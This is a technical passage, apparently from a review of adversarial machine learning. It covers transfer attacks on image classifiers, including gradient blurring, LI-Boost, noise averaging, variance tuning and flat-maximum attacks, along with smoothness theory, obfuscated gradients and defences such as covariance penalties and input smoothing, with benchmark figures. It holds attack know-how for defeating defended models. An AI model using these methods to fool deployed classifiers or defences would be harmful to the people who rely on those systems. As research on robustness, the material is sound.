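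Blurring the gradient is the correct first step towards a perturbation that still works when shifted slightly relative to the photograph. The shifted-copies objective instead measures how well a perturbation works when it and the photograph shift together. Later steps of LI-Boost differ from a simple blur because each shifted perturbation produces a slightly different image and therefore a different gradient.

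### Shared low frequencies

Another explanation, independent of shifts, is that convolution with a smooth kernel removes high frequencies from the gradient. This improves transfer if the surrogate and target agree more at low frequencies than at high ones.

To see when this works, suppose that the surrogate's and target's gradients each consist of a shared part and a part of their own, all at right angles to one another. Let the shared part have norm 1 at both low and high frequencies, and let the surrogate's own part have norm 1 at low frequencies and 3 at high ones. The surrogate's whole gradient then has norm √12. Only the shared part contributes to the gain on the target, so an ℓ2 perturbation of norm ε along the whole gradient gains 2ε/√12 = 0.58ε there. Keeping only the low frequencies raises the gain on the target to ε/√2 = 0.71ε, but lowers the gain on the surrogate from 3.46ε to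 1.41ε.

The advantage disappears if the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate is no larger at high frequencies than at low ones. If that part has norm 1 in both ranges, the whole gradient gains ε on the target, and removing high frequencies lowers the gain to 0.71ε. The theory therefore predicts that blurring will improve transfer between some pairs of models and reduce it between others.

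In the earlier linear calculation, estimation errors from a limited training set are largest at high frequencies, which is one reason to expect the part of the gradient specific to the surrogate to be larger there. However, models trained on the same photographs may share some of those errors. Defences also increase the benefit of smoothing. Adversarial training moves a model's gradient towards low frequencies, as Yin, Maiya and their colleagues found, and denoising and compression remove fine detail from the perturbation before it reaches the classifier.

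Gradient blurring was in use before the shifted-image argument for it appeared. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe their winning entry in the targeted track of an attack competition, where the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong label. They applied a Gaussian filter to the gradient to reduce overfitting to the surrogate models. The perturbation budget was 32 grey levels, and the time limit allowed only ten steps.

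In tests by Sharma, Le and Alzantot on 1,000 images, smoothing the gradient raised targeted success from 0.12% to 29.6% on NASNet, an ordinary network that was not among the surrogates. Success rose from 0% to 62.9% on the denoising defence, but fell modestly in the white-box setting, from 87.4% to 82.4% on an adversarially trained surrogate. They described the effect of smoothing as "not well-understood".

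Sharma and colleagues later tested the role of frequency directly by running transfer attacks from four sets of surrogates to five defended targets. The targets were an adversarially trained network on its own and the same network behind each of the four best preprocessing defences from the 2017 competition. In one comparison, the low-frequency attack kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, or 18% of all components.

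When any wrong label counted as a success, low-frequency perturbations transferred to the defended models much better than unrestricted ones. As in the white-box tests, the other frequency restrictions generally did worse. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking and then enlarging it, produced the same trends as the frequency cutoff.

Models with preprocessing defences were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an ordinary model. Limiting perturbations to low frequencies improved attacks only on defended targets. Attacks from ordinary surrogates on NASNet, an ordinary network, did not improve. This version of NASNet takes 331-pixel images, so the 299-pixel photographs would have to be enlarged to fit it, which preserves fine detail. The contrast with VGG-16 would be expected if image size explains the gains there, but neither paper tested that explanation.

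In this study, low-frequency perturbations did not achieve targeted transfer to the defended models, unlike the smoothed perturbations of Sharma, Le and Alzantot. The choice of surrogates may explain part of the difference. Sharma, Le and Alzantot's surrogates included the adversarially trained network that one of the defended targets used, while this study kept surrogates and targets separate. But shared models cannot explain the earlier gain on NASNet.

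On CIFAR-10, the restriction did not help. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a budget of 8 grey levels, using another adversarially trained network as the surrogate. Success fell from 38.1% with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 28.8% with 16 and 20.0% with 4. With an ordinary surrogate, success was about 14% whatever the restriction, barely above the target's 12.9% error rate on clean images. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the limited range of frequencies in such small pictures. Another possibility, suggested by the numerical example above, is that the two adversarially trained networks shared enough high-frequency detail to make it worth keeping.

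### Transformer targets

Most of the original tests used convolutional targets. Liu and Wang also tested transformers, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16 grey levels and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table compares the momentum attack with three variants of it, showing success rates in per cent, averaged over the targets in each group.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
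|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 94.9 | 36.6 | 19.9 |
| Momentum with blurred gradient | 82.8 | 38.3 | 20.9 |
| LI-Boost | 97.0 | 51.1 | 32.2 |
| LI-Boost with blurred gradient | 88.4 | 42.8 | 25.4 |

Blurring gained less than two points on either group of unseen targets and lost 12 points on the surrogate. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that removing high frequencies does little to help attacks transfer between ordinary models. The small gain on transformers also shows that a smoother perturbation does not by itself overcome the differences between architectures.

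LI-Boost helped far more, even though its first step is a blur. At each step it used 30 copies of the perturbation, shifted by up to six pixels, so it needed 30 times as many gradients. Giving the plain momentum attack the same number of gradients lowered its success on Inception v3 from 34.5% to 30.4%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. One likely cause is that LI-Boost evaluates the gradient at 30 slightly different images instead of blurring a single gradient, although the weights it gives to different shifts may also matter.

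Liu and Wang call the two methods complementary because LI-Boost improves the blurred attack, but adding the blur to LI-Boost made it less successful on both groups of targets.

They also measured "local invariance", the share of small shifts after which a perturbation still fools the surrogate on the original photograph. For shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, it was 0.24 for the momentum attack and 0.41 with LI-Boost. A gradient with short-range correlation would be expected to produce a low value, because moving the perturbation by a few pixels then removes most of the first-order gain. Across attack methods, perturbations with higher local invariance tended to transfer better. This is weak evidence that local invariance improves transfer, because a perturbation that pushes the image far past the decision boundary can remain effective after both a small shift and a change of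 model.

The same study's results on defended models limit how far the 2018 and 2019 findings extend. LI-Boost raised the momentum attack's success rate from 21.0% to 30.3% on IncRes-v2ens and from 19.2% to 33.3% on the denoiser HGD. It barely helped against a network trained on adversarial examples made against itself (33.7% to 34.3%) or against MIMIR, a recent form of adversarial training for transformers (6.7% to 7.2%). The older ensemble-trained networks may therefore have a weakness that other forms of adversarial training largely remove.

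In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared transfer attacks under common settings, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 grey levels. One of these attacks, PI-FGSM, also spreads changes to neighbouring pixels, but by a different rule. It takes large steps, and when the accumulated change at a pixel exceeds the budget, it passes the excess to the surrounding pixels.

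Compared with the momentum attack, PI-FGSM raised average success on three other convolutional networks from 49.6% to 64.0% and on five defences from 31.5% to 42.2%. On four transformers, it lowered average success from 22.8% to 19.8%. Success fell most on Swin, from 28.1% to 20.6%, but rose slightly on the basic vision transformer ViT, from 14.5% to 16.3%. PI-FGSM also changes the step size and does not use momentum, so spreading the perturbation may not explain all of these differences.

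The loss on transformers is hard to explain by frequency alone, because the frequency-filtering experiments described earlier showed that low and middle frequencies can harm transformers. A perturbation can contain mostly low frequencies and still have the wrong pattern for a particular target. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, VMI-FGSM, which averages the gradient over randomly altered images, did better than PI-FGSM on all four transformers, with success rates between 31.9% and 54.5%.

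### Visible texture and the adaptive kernel

Blurring the gradient before the sign step makes neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction, so the perturbation has broad patches instead of fine grain. Every pixel still changes by the full budget, so the perturbation is no fainter. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, found this patchy texture especially noticeable in smooth parts of an image. They wanted to alter portraits so that face-swapping software would fail to copy the person's identity, without making the portraits look unnatural.

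Their adaptive kernel depends on the photograph. At each pixel, they calculate a local contrast c, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A gradient value at distance D from that pixel then receives the weight

(cD + 1)/(D + 1),

before division by the sum of the weights. D is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. Where the contrast is highest, c = 1 and the kernel is uniform. In a perfectly flat area, c = 0 and the weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the pixel's own gradient counts for more.

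This kernel blurs considerably even in flat areas. In a 15 × 15 kernel with c = 0, 62% of the weight lies more than three pixels from the centre and 2.3% falls on the central pixel, compared with 78% and 0.4% in a uniform kernel.

Zhang and colleagues used the opposite rule in their white-box attack, smoothing most strongly in flat areas. Their attack had no final sign step, so smoothing could reduce the amplitude of fine grain. If a sign step followed the smoothing in Lyu and colleagues' attack, the amplitude would stay the same and stronger smoothing would produce larger patches. The better rule for hiding a perturbation therefore depends on what the attack does after smoothing.

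Lyu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their operation is not translation-invariant, although they keep the term in its name. Because the kernel changes from pixel to pixel, its weights no longer correspond to a fixed set of image shifts.

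## Smoothness of the loss between nearby images

Blurring across pixels relies on the gradient's pattern within one image. Any attack that takes steps of noticeable size also relies on the gradient changing slowly between nearby images. The gradient it follows describes only the image where the step begins, so if the gradient changes quickly nearby, the step may not raise the loss as predicted.

Theorists limit this change by assuming that the loss is β-smooth, which means that

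‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ β‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of images x and x′. A linear loss has β = 0, and a larger β allows the gradient to change more over the same distance.

### How far one step can go

When the image moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the total rise in the loss is the slope added up along the way:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

At a fraction t of the distance, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖₂, so the slope is at least g·δ − βt‖δ‖₂². Integrating over t gives

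L(x + δ) ≥ L(x) + g·δ − (β/2)‖δ‖₂².

Curvature can reduce the first-order gain by at most the last term, and the same argument with the sign reversed shows that it can increase the gain by at most the same amount.

Suppose that ‖g‖₂ = 2 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. A full step along the gradient then raises the loss by 1 to first order. If β = 1, curvature can reduce this gain by at most 0.125, so the loss rises by at least 0.875. If β = 10, curvature can change the result by up to 1.25 in either direction, so the loss could fall by as much as 0.25 or rise by as much as 2.25.

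A step of length s along the gradient is guaranteed to raise the loss by at least ‖g‖₂s − βs²/2, which is largest at s = ‖g‖₂/β. With β = 1, that length is 2, four times the budget, so the best guarantee within the budget comes from a single step that uses all of it. This step raises the loss by at least 0.875, and no perturbation within the budget can raise it by more than 1.125, so the step achieves at least about 78% of the maximum.

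With β = 10, the guaranteed increase in the loss is largest for a step of length 0.2 and falls to zero at 0.4. An attacker who wants every step to raise the loss has to stop before that point, compute a new gradient and continue, as PGD does. Crossing the budget in steps of 0.2 takes at least three steps, and often more, because the gradient shrinks near a peak of the loss, where a step of fixed length can overshoot.

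The condition for FGSM is similar. If every gradient entry has magnitude m, the sign step raises the loss by at least εd(m − βε/2), which is positive when ε is below 2m/β. The number of pixels, d, multiplies both terms, so it does not affect the condition. PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the digit classifier Roth and colleagues attacked, so a single step of 32 grey levels was much too long for that classifier.

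### Kinks in ReLU networks

No finite β describes a ReLU network exactly. As long as the same units are active, the class scores are a linear function of the image, but the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. For example, the gradient of max(0, x) is 0 below zero and 1 above it. For the points −h and h, β would have to be at least 1/(2h), which grows without limit as h shrinks.

The assumption can still work for steps that cross many small kinks. Suppose the gradient along a line rises by 0.1 at each kink and the kinks are 0.01 apart. The gradients at two points a distance r apart then differ by at most 10r + 0.1. For a step of 0.5, this is 5.1, close to the limit of 5 for β = 10. For a step of 0.001, one kink can change the gradient by 0.1, ten times the limit for β = 10. A value of β for a ReLU network is therefore meaningful only for steps of a stated size.

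### Successive gradients on an attack path

Ilyas and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they attacked with NES. It corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Under an ℓ2 budget, a short step along the previous gradient would therefore keep about 90% of the first-order gain. The gradients remained correlated even at a step size of 4.0, which Ilyas and colleagues describe as typical for the entire budget.

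This similarity lets the bandit attack reuse its gradient estimate from one step to the next, but only for a limited number of steps. If each step turned the gradient in a new direction unrelated to earlier turns, the similarity would fall to about 0.35 after ten steps.

The measurement may understate how quickly the gradient changes direction in a white-box attack. The measured path followed NES estimates, which are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The gradient could change direction faster when the attacker steps directly along it.

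### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the rapidly changing part of the gradient is mostly specific to one model. They made copies of the image with Gaussian noise ξ of standard deviation σ and used the average gradient,

G(x) = E[g(x + ξ)].

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so G is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, E[L(x + ξ)].

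A loss that depends on one pixel shows why this can help. In L(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.1, but the gradient, 1 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. Averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 0.05 removes almost all of the ripple and leaves a gradient of about 1. The average needs many noisy copies to be accurate, with a typical error of 1.6 for 20 copies and 0.22 for 1,000.

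Smoothing also removes the kinks of a ReLU network. If the gradient norm never exceeds M, the smoothed loss is β-smooth with β no larger than M/σ. More noise makes the loss smoother but less like the original. Wu and colleagues accordingly found that attacks transferred best at an intermediate σ, about 15 grey levels for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

Unlike a blur, averaging over noisy copies never mixes the gradients of different pixels, as two of the earlier toy losses show. For x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, averaging leaves the alternating gradient unchanged, while a blur with the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 reduces it to zero away from the borders. For sin(1000(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)), a blur leaves the gradient at the middle pixels unchanged, but averaging over copies with noise of standard deviation 0.003 removes almost all of it. In a real network, averaging can also make the pattern smoother if the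 fine grain varies between copies and the broad patches do not. Averaging would not remove grids left by downsampling, because they stay in the same place in every copy.

To test whether models share the averaged gradient, Wu and colleagues compared it with a target's ordinary gradient on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, for two pairs of networks. The cosine similarity rose steadily with the number of copies. They also split ResNet-34's gradient at one photograph into a part along G and a remainder at right angles to G. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change along G also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not.

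They then compared transfer attacks that used 100 gradients per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 15 grey levels. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the averaged attack took five, each averaging the gradients from 20 copies of the image. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% for attacks from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. The smaller number of steps probably does not explain these gains. In another test, from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, the ordinary attack succeeded on 58.7% of images with five steps and 62.2% with 100.

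Averaging cannot create a direction shared with the target model if the surrogate has none. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20 as the surrogate, averaging raised FGSM's success rate against DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. But when the surrogate was LeNet, a small network with a clean accuracy of only 76.9%, the success rate against ResNet-20 and DenseNet stayed at about 29%.

### Variance tuning and flat maxima

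Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combined a similar average with momentum. Let G(x) now be the average gradient over copies of x with uniform noise. At step t, their attack adds the following direction, after rescaling, to the running sum of past gradients:

g(x_t) + G(x_{t−1}) − g(x_{t−1}).

They call the difference G − g the "gradient variance", although it is a vector, not a statistical variance. If the gradient were the same at both steps, the first and last terms would cancel and leave the average G(x_{t−1}). Successive gradients are highly similar, so variance tuning is close to ordinary averaging over copies.

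Wang and He used 20 copies and noise of up to 24 grey levels per pixel, 1.5 times the perturbation budget. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the momentum attack's success from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4 and from 6.2% to 17.5% on the adversarially trained IncRes-v2ens. The attack fooled the surrogate on every image both with and without variance tuning.

Flat-maximum attacks look for a perturbed image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss. The idea comes from model training, where solutions in flat regions of the training loss often generalize better. It could plausibly help perturbations transfer if the target model's loss resembles the surrogate's with its peaks slightly displaced. Suppose one surrogate peak has a loss of 5 and falls by 10 per unit of distance, while another has a loss of 4 and falls by 1. If the target's peaks are each displaced by 0.3,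 the perturbation at the first surrogate peak has a loss of 2 on the target, and the one at the second has a loss of 3.7. Real models may differ in more complicated ways.

One such attack, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), maximizes the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood, as *Maximin Expected Flatness*, named in full below, formulates it:

max over x_adv of min over x′ near x_adv of L(x′, y).

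Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, instead subtract a penalty on the gradient's norm and maximize L − λ‖g‖₂. The derivative of this objective is g + λHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and v = −g/‖g‖₂. Computing H is expensive, but the product Hv is roughly the change in the gradient over a short step a along v, divided by a. Substituting this gives

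(1 − λ/a)·g(x) + (λ/a)·g(x + av).

The attack, called PGN, therefore combines the gradient at an image with the gradient a short step away in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this at 20 random images near the current one and averages the results. Weighting the two gradients equally worked best.

The printed algorithm divides the downhill step by the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Taken literally, this spreads a total change of 0.006 over 268,203 pixel values, so the two gradients would be nearly identical. Dividing by the average magnitude of the gradient's entries would give a useful step.

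With Inception v3 as the surrogate, PGN succeeded on 90.6% of images against Inception v4, compared with 84.5% for RAP and 74.8% for variance tuning. Against IncRes-v2ens, the rates were 45.3%, 31.9% and 25.0%. Ge and colleagues say the gains confirm that flatness improves transfer, but acknowledge that they have no theory to explain it. PGN also averages over random images up to 48 grey levels away, twice the range that variance tuning uses, so the penalty may not account for all of its advantage.

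Wang and colleagues included these methods in their benchmark, as well as MEF, a later flat-maximum attack that samples nearby images to approximate the worst ones. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) introduced MEF. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the targets in each group.

| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
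|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Momentum with blurred gradient | 47.9 | 18.5 | 37.7 |
| Variance tuning | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| RAP | 78.9 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
| PGN | 86.8 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 |

All four methods that use nearby images helped against every group, while blurring across pixels helped only against the defences. Much of the four methods' gain against defences came from those that preprocess the image. Against the adversarially trained network, the momentum attack succeeded on 40.6% of images and PGN, the best of the six attacks, succeeded on 49.0%.

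The benchmark shares authors with both variance tuning and PGN, so it is not independent evidence. It also runs each attack for ten steps without equalizing the number of gradients. In Ge and colleagues' settings, PGN computes 40 gradients per step, variance tuning 21 and momentum one. Variance tuning is also used in other fields. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes it among seven attacks on medical-imaging models, at perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels.

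### Learning rate and two kinds of attack

A defender can also change how smooth the target's loss is. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, did this by adjusting ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Earlier work had found that lower learning rates lead to solutions where the training loss curves more sharply as the weights change. Zimmer and Karame checked whether the loss also curves more sharply as the image changes.

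They computed the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction, for 100 CIFAR-10 images. It rose as the learning rate fell. They also compared each target's gradients with those of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones.

The transfer attack used ten surrogates and searched for flat regions of high loss. The query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries. Both could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

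| Learning rate | Clean images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

Lowering the learning rate thus made the model more robust to the transfer attack but less robust to the query attack. Clean accuracy also fell, but this explains only part of the drop in accuracy under the query attack, which fell from 27% to 16% as a share of clean accuracy. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer from 11% to 20% but lowered accuracy under queries from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

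Gradient similarity explains the first effect. Under an ℓ2 limit, a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient achieves a fraction of the target's maximum first-order gain equal to the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, so a similarity of 0.25 yields a quarter of the maximum. A query attacker tests the target directly, so a mismatch between the target's gradient and a surrogate's offers no protection.

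Curvature may explain the second effect. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm r can raise a β-smooth loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + βr²/2. If ‖g‖₂ = 2 and the model misclassifies the image once the loss rises by 1, the attacker needs a norm of at least 0.45 when β = 1 and at least 0.29 when β = 10. Higher curvature therefore makes smaller successful perturbations possible, but it does not guarantee that they exist or that a query attack can find them.

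Zimmer and Karame also state as a proposition that a less smooth target lowers an upper bound on the probability of transfer, but their formula does not support this for curvature alone. Curvature appears with a minus sign in the denominator, so increasing it raises the bound. Only the lower gradient similarity reduces the bound, and the link between curvature and similarity was found experimentally.

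The curvature measurement captures only part of the loss's roughness. ResNet-18 uses ReLUs, so its class scores are piecewise linear, and second derivatives miss the kinks where the linear pieces meet. They measure only the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores, and this curvature depends partly on the model's confidence. The larger eigenvalues at low learning rates could therefore reflect less confident predictions as well as a rougher loss.

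All ten surrogates used the default training settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker who trained surrogates at the target's own learning rate might recover some of the lost similarity. If so, the protection would depend on keeping the training settings secret.

The trade-off is also avoidable. The best single model from a search over learning rate, batch size and two other settings kept 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training, which took much more computation, gave about 86%, 69% and 68%. Combining three models trained on separate parts of the data took less computation than adversarial training and reached 90%, 51% and 47%.

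### Misleading gradients in robustness tests

A non-smooth loss can also make a vulnerable model appear robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced values before classification. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. But a change of 9 grey levels is enough to move any pixel to a neighbouring value. The classifier behind the rounding may be as easy to fool as before, even though PGD finds no successful attacks.

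Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called such gradients obfuscated and warned that they give a false sense of security. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have a mild form of the same problem, because small local fluctuations in the loss obscure the direction that would fool other models.

Evaluators now combine attacks that fail for different reasons. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtering, provides an example. Its tests include PGD, momentum, variance tuning and AutoAttack, as well as Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They also include two techniques that adapt a gradient attack to the defence:

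- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a differentiable function when computing the gradient. For the rounding defence, the attacker could pretend in the backward pass that rounding leaves each pixel unchanged.
- Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over a defence's random choices, such as random resizing. It resembles averaging over noisy copies, but the randomness comes from the defence instead of the attacker.

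Gradient-free attacks are a useful check because a white-box attacker could use any perturbation they find. If Square Attack fools a model on images where PGD fails, PGD missed a perturbation within the budget. Transfer attacks alone are a weaker check. At the lowest learning rate in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model kept 48% accuracy under transfer but only 13% under a 500-query attack.

Raising the budget provides another check. If each pixel can change by 128 grey levels out of 255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be more accurate than one that gives every image the same label. If accuracy under PGD stays above that level, the attack has failed to find perturbations that exist.

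## Defences and robustness estimates that assume a correlation structure

Some defences, and some estimates of how vulnerable classifiers must be, depend on an assumption about how pixels are correlated. The simplest case is random noise with a known covariance.

### Noise with a given covariance

Let ξ be noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose entry Σᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise at pixels i and j. To first order, the noise changes the loss by g·ξ. This change has mean zero and variance gᵀΣg, which is the sum of gᵢgⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pixels i and j, including i = j.

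If the noise on four pixels has variance 1 at each pixel and a correlation of 0.5 between every two, its dot product with the gradient g = (1, 1, 1, 1) has variance 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, compared with 4 for independent noise. For g = (1, −1, 1, −1), four of the twelve ordered pairs of different pixels have matching signs and eight have opposite signs, so the variance is 4 + (4 − 8) × 0.5 = 2. Positively correlated noise therefore disturbs a network more than independent noise does when the gradient is smooth, and less when the gradient alternates in sign.

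This noise has a typical ℓ2 norm of 2. An attacker who knows the gradient raises the loss by 2 × 2 = 4 with an ℓ2 perturbation of that size, whether the gradient is smooth or alternating. The noise typically changes the loss by 3.2 on the smooth gradient and by 1.4 on the alternating one.

### A penalty built from the covariance

Roth and colleagues derived a training penalty from the average loss under such noise. If the loss is expanded to second order, the first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

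E[L(x + ξ)] ≈ L(x) + ½ tr(HΣ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. Differentiating it twice gives

H = ggᵀ − Q/p,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of p. The first part contributes ½gᵀΣg, half the variance of the first-order change.

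The second part drops out if the network's probabilities are correct. Each label then occurs as often as the network predicts, so averaging Q/p over the labels gives the sum of the matrices Q for all labels. The probabilities add up to 1 at every image, so this sum is zero. The training objective becomes the average over training images of

L(x, y) + (λ/2) gᵀΣg,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

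A two-class example shows how the penalty depends on the assumption that the network's probabilities are correct. Suppose the network gives one label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) = 0.9, where s is its score. The curvature of the loss with respect to s is p(1 − p) = 0.09, whichever label is correct. The penalty replaces this curvature with the squared slope, which is 0.01 if the more likely label is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the more likely label is correct 90% of the time, the squared slope averages 0.09, which equals the curvature. But if the network classifies every training image correctly, the squared slope is always 0.01, and the penalty is one ninth of the curvature.

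If Σ is the identity matrix, the penalty reduces to (λ/2)‖g‖₂², which ignores correlation. Roth and colleagues instead estimated Σ from adversarial perturbations during training, using a running average that gave each new batch a weight of 0.1. They got almost the same results whether they estimated Σ from raw gradients, gradient signs, FGSM or PGD.

If Σ were fixed, the network could easily reduce gᵀΣg without becoming more robust to ℓ2 attacks. In the four-pixel example, changing the gradient from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, −1, 1, −1) cuts gᵀΣg from 10 to 2 but leaves the ℓ2 attack just as strong. Recomputing Σ makes this harder because the estimate changes with the gradient.

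### Random noise and optimised attacks

To test the penalty, Roth and colleagues added random correlated noise to each CIFAR-10 test image 100 times and scored the network on the worst result. When the noise had a decay length of about 16 pixels, the network was over 25 percentage points more accurate with the structured penalty than with the plain gradient-norm penalty. With noise that had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 65.8% for the structured penalty and 48.7% for the plain one. A network trained directly on correlated noise reached 57.9%, and an ordinary network reached 46.5%.

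In these tests, the penalty appears to have used the same covariance as the noise. Roth and colleagues explain that its performance approaches that of the plain penalty when the decay length goes to zero, because the synthetic covariance then becomes the identity matrix. The defender therefore knew the kind of noise in advance, and the noise did not depend on the network.

PGD with access to the network's gradient gave a different result. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. For the budget of 8 grey levels out of 255, Roth and colleagues chose penalties weak enough to preserve accuracy on clean images. The penalties on the networks tested at 4 grey levels affected clean accuracy more.

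| Training | Clean images | PGD, 8 grey levels | Clean images | PGD, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 11.2 | 84.0 | 17.0 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 83.3 | 11.2 | 80.3 | 46.7 |
| Structured penalty | 84.2 | 10.0 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| PGD adversarial training | 77.7 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 57.8 |

At 8 grey levels, neither penalty protected the network. At 4, both helped considerably, but the penalty that accounted for correlation did only half a point better than the plain one. The two also performed similarly on MNIST at 32 grey levels, at 89.5% and 90.0%. Robustness to correlated noise therefore did not provide robustness to an optimised attack.

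This is unsurprising, because an attack is much stronger than random noise of the same norm. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst of 100 independent noise patterns with variance 1 gains about 2.5‖g‖₂ to first order. An ℓ2 attack with the same norm as the noise gains √3072 × ‖g‖₂, or about 55‖g‖₂, on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. Correlated noise can do better than independent noise against a smooth gradient, but it still finds the right pattern only by chance.

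The structured penalty looked much stronger when the attacker used another model's gradient. At 8 grey levels, the network with the structured penalty kept 74.3% accuracy against PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network, compared with 75.0% for the plain penalty.

### Smoothing the input

Blurring an image before classifying it weakens a perturbation whose neighbouring values are unrelated or opposite. Averaging nine pixels reduces independent changes to a third of their size but leaves a constant change intact. Learned denoisers are more selective, but they also have to separate the perturbation from the picture.

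An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the gradient calculation. If the matrix K performs the blur, the loss is L(Kx, y), and its gradient with respect to x is Kᵀg, where g is now the classifier's gradient at the blurred image. Backpropagation gives the attacker this smoothed gradient automatically.

For the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) and the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 from the earlier examples, the blur reduces the gain from the ℓ2 perturbation (1.6, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4) from 10 to 3.0. An attacker who follows the smoothed gradient (1.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1) with a perturbation of the same norm gains 4.0. The blur therefore reduces the attacker's best gain by 6.0, but a test with the old perturbation overstates this reduction as 7.0.

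Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, built smooth perturbations without using any information about the defence. Their attack, also called SmoothFool, repeats four steps until the label changes:

1. It runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. It computes the direction w at right angles to the boundary there, from the difference between the gradients of two class scores.
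3. It blurs w to get a smooth direction w̃, and moves the image along w̃ as far as a flat boundary would require.
4. It corrects pixels that have gone beyond black or white, spreading each correction over the neighbouring pixels so that the perturbation stays smooth.

If the decision boundary is flat, the smooth perturbation is 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest one, where θ is the angle between w and w̃. A cosine similarity of 0.5 therefore doubles the norm. With a Gaussian blur of 2 pixels, the average norm rose from 0.28 to 0.55 on ResNet-101 and from 0.32 to 0.35 on Inception v3, both trained on ImageNet. It rose about eightfold on the two CIFAR-10 networks, so the 1.8-fold increase that Dabouei and colleagues give in their text does not apply to all their datasets. SmoothFool still succeeded on more than 99.9% of images.

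On CIFAR-10, half of the images remained vulnerable even with a blur about as wide as the image. At that width, the perturbation is nearly a uniform change of colour across the image.

Dabouei and colleagues then tested perturbations against defended versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded, with the width of SmoothFool's blur in pixels. HGD is the denoiser described earlier. MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce ordinary images, to move an input towards such images.

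| Defence | DeepFool | SmoothFool, 1 | SmoothFool, 3 | SmoothFool, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 11.2 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| MagNet | 8.9 | 46.4 | 65.5 | 52.6 |
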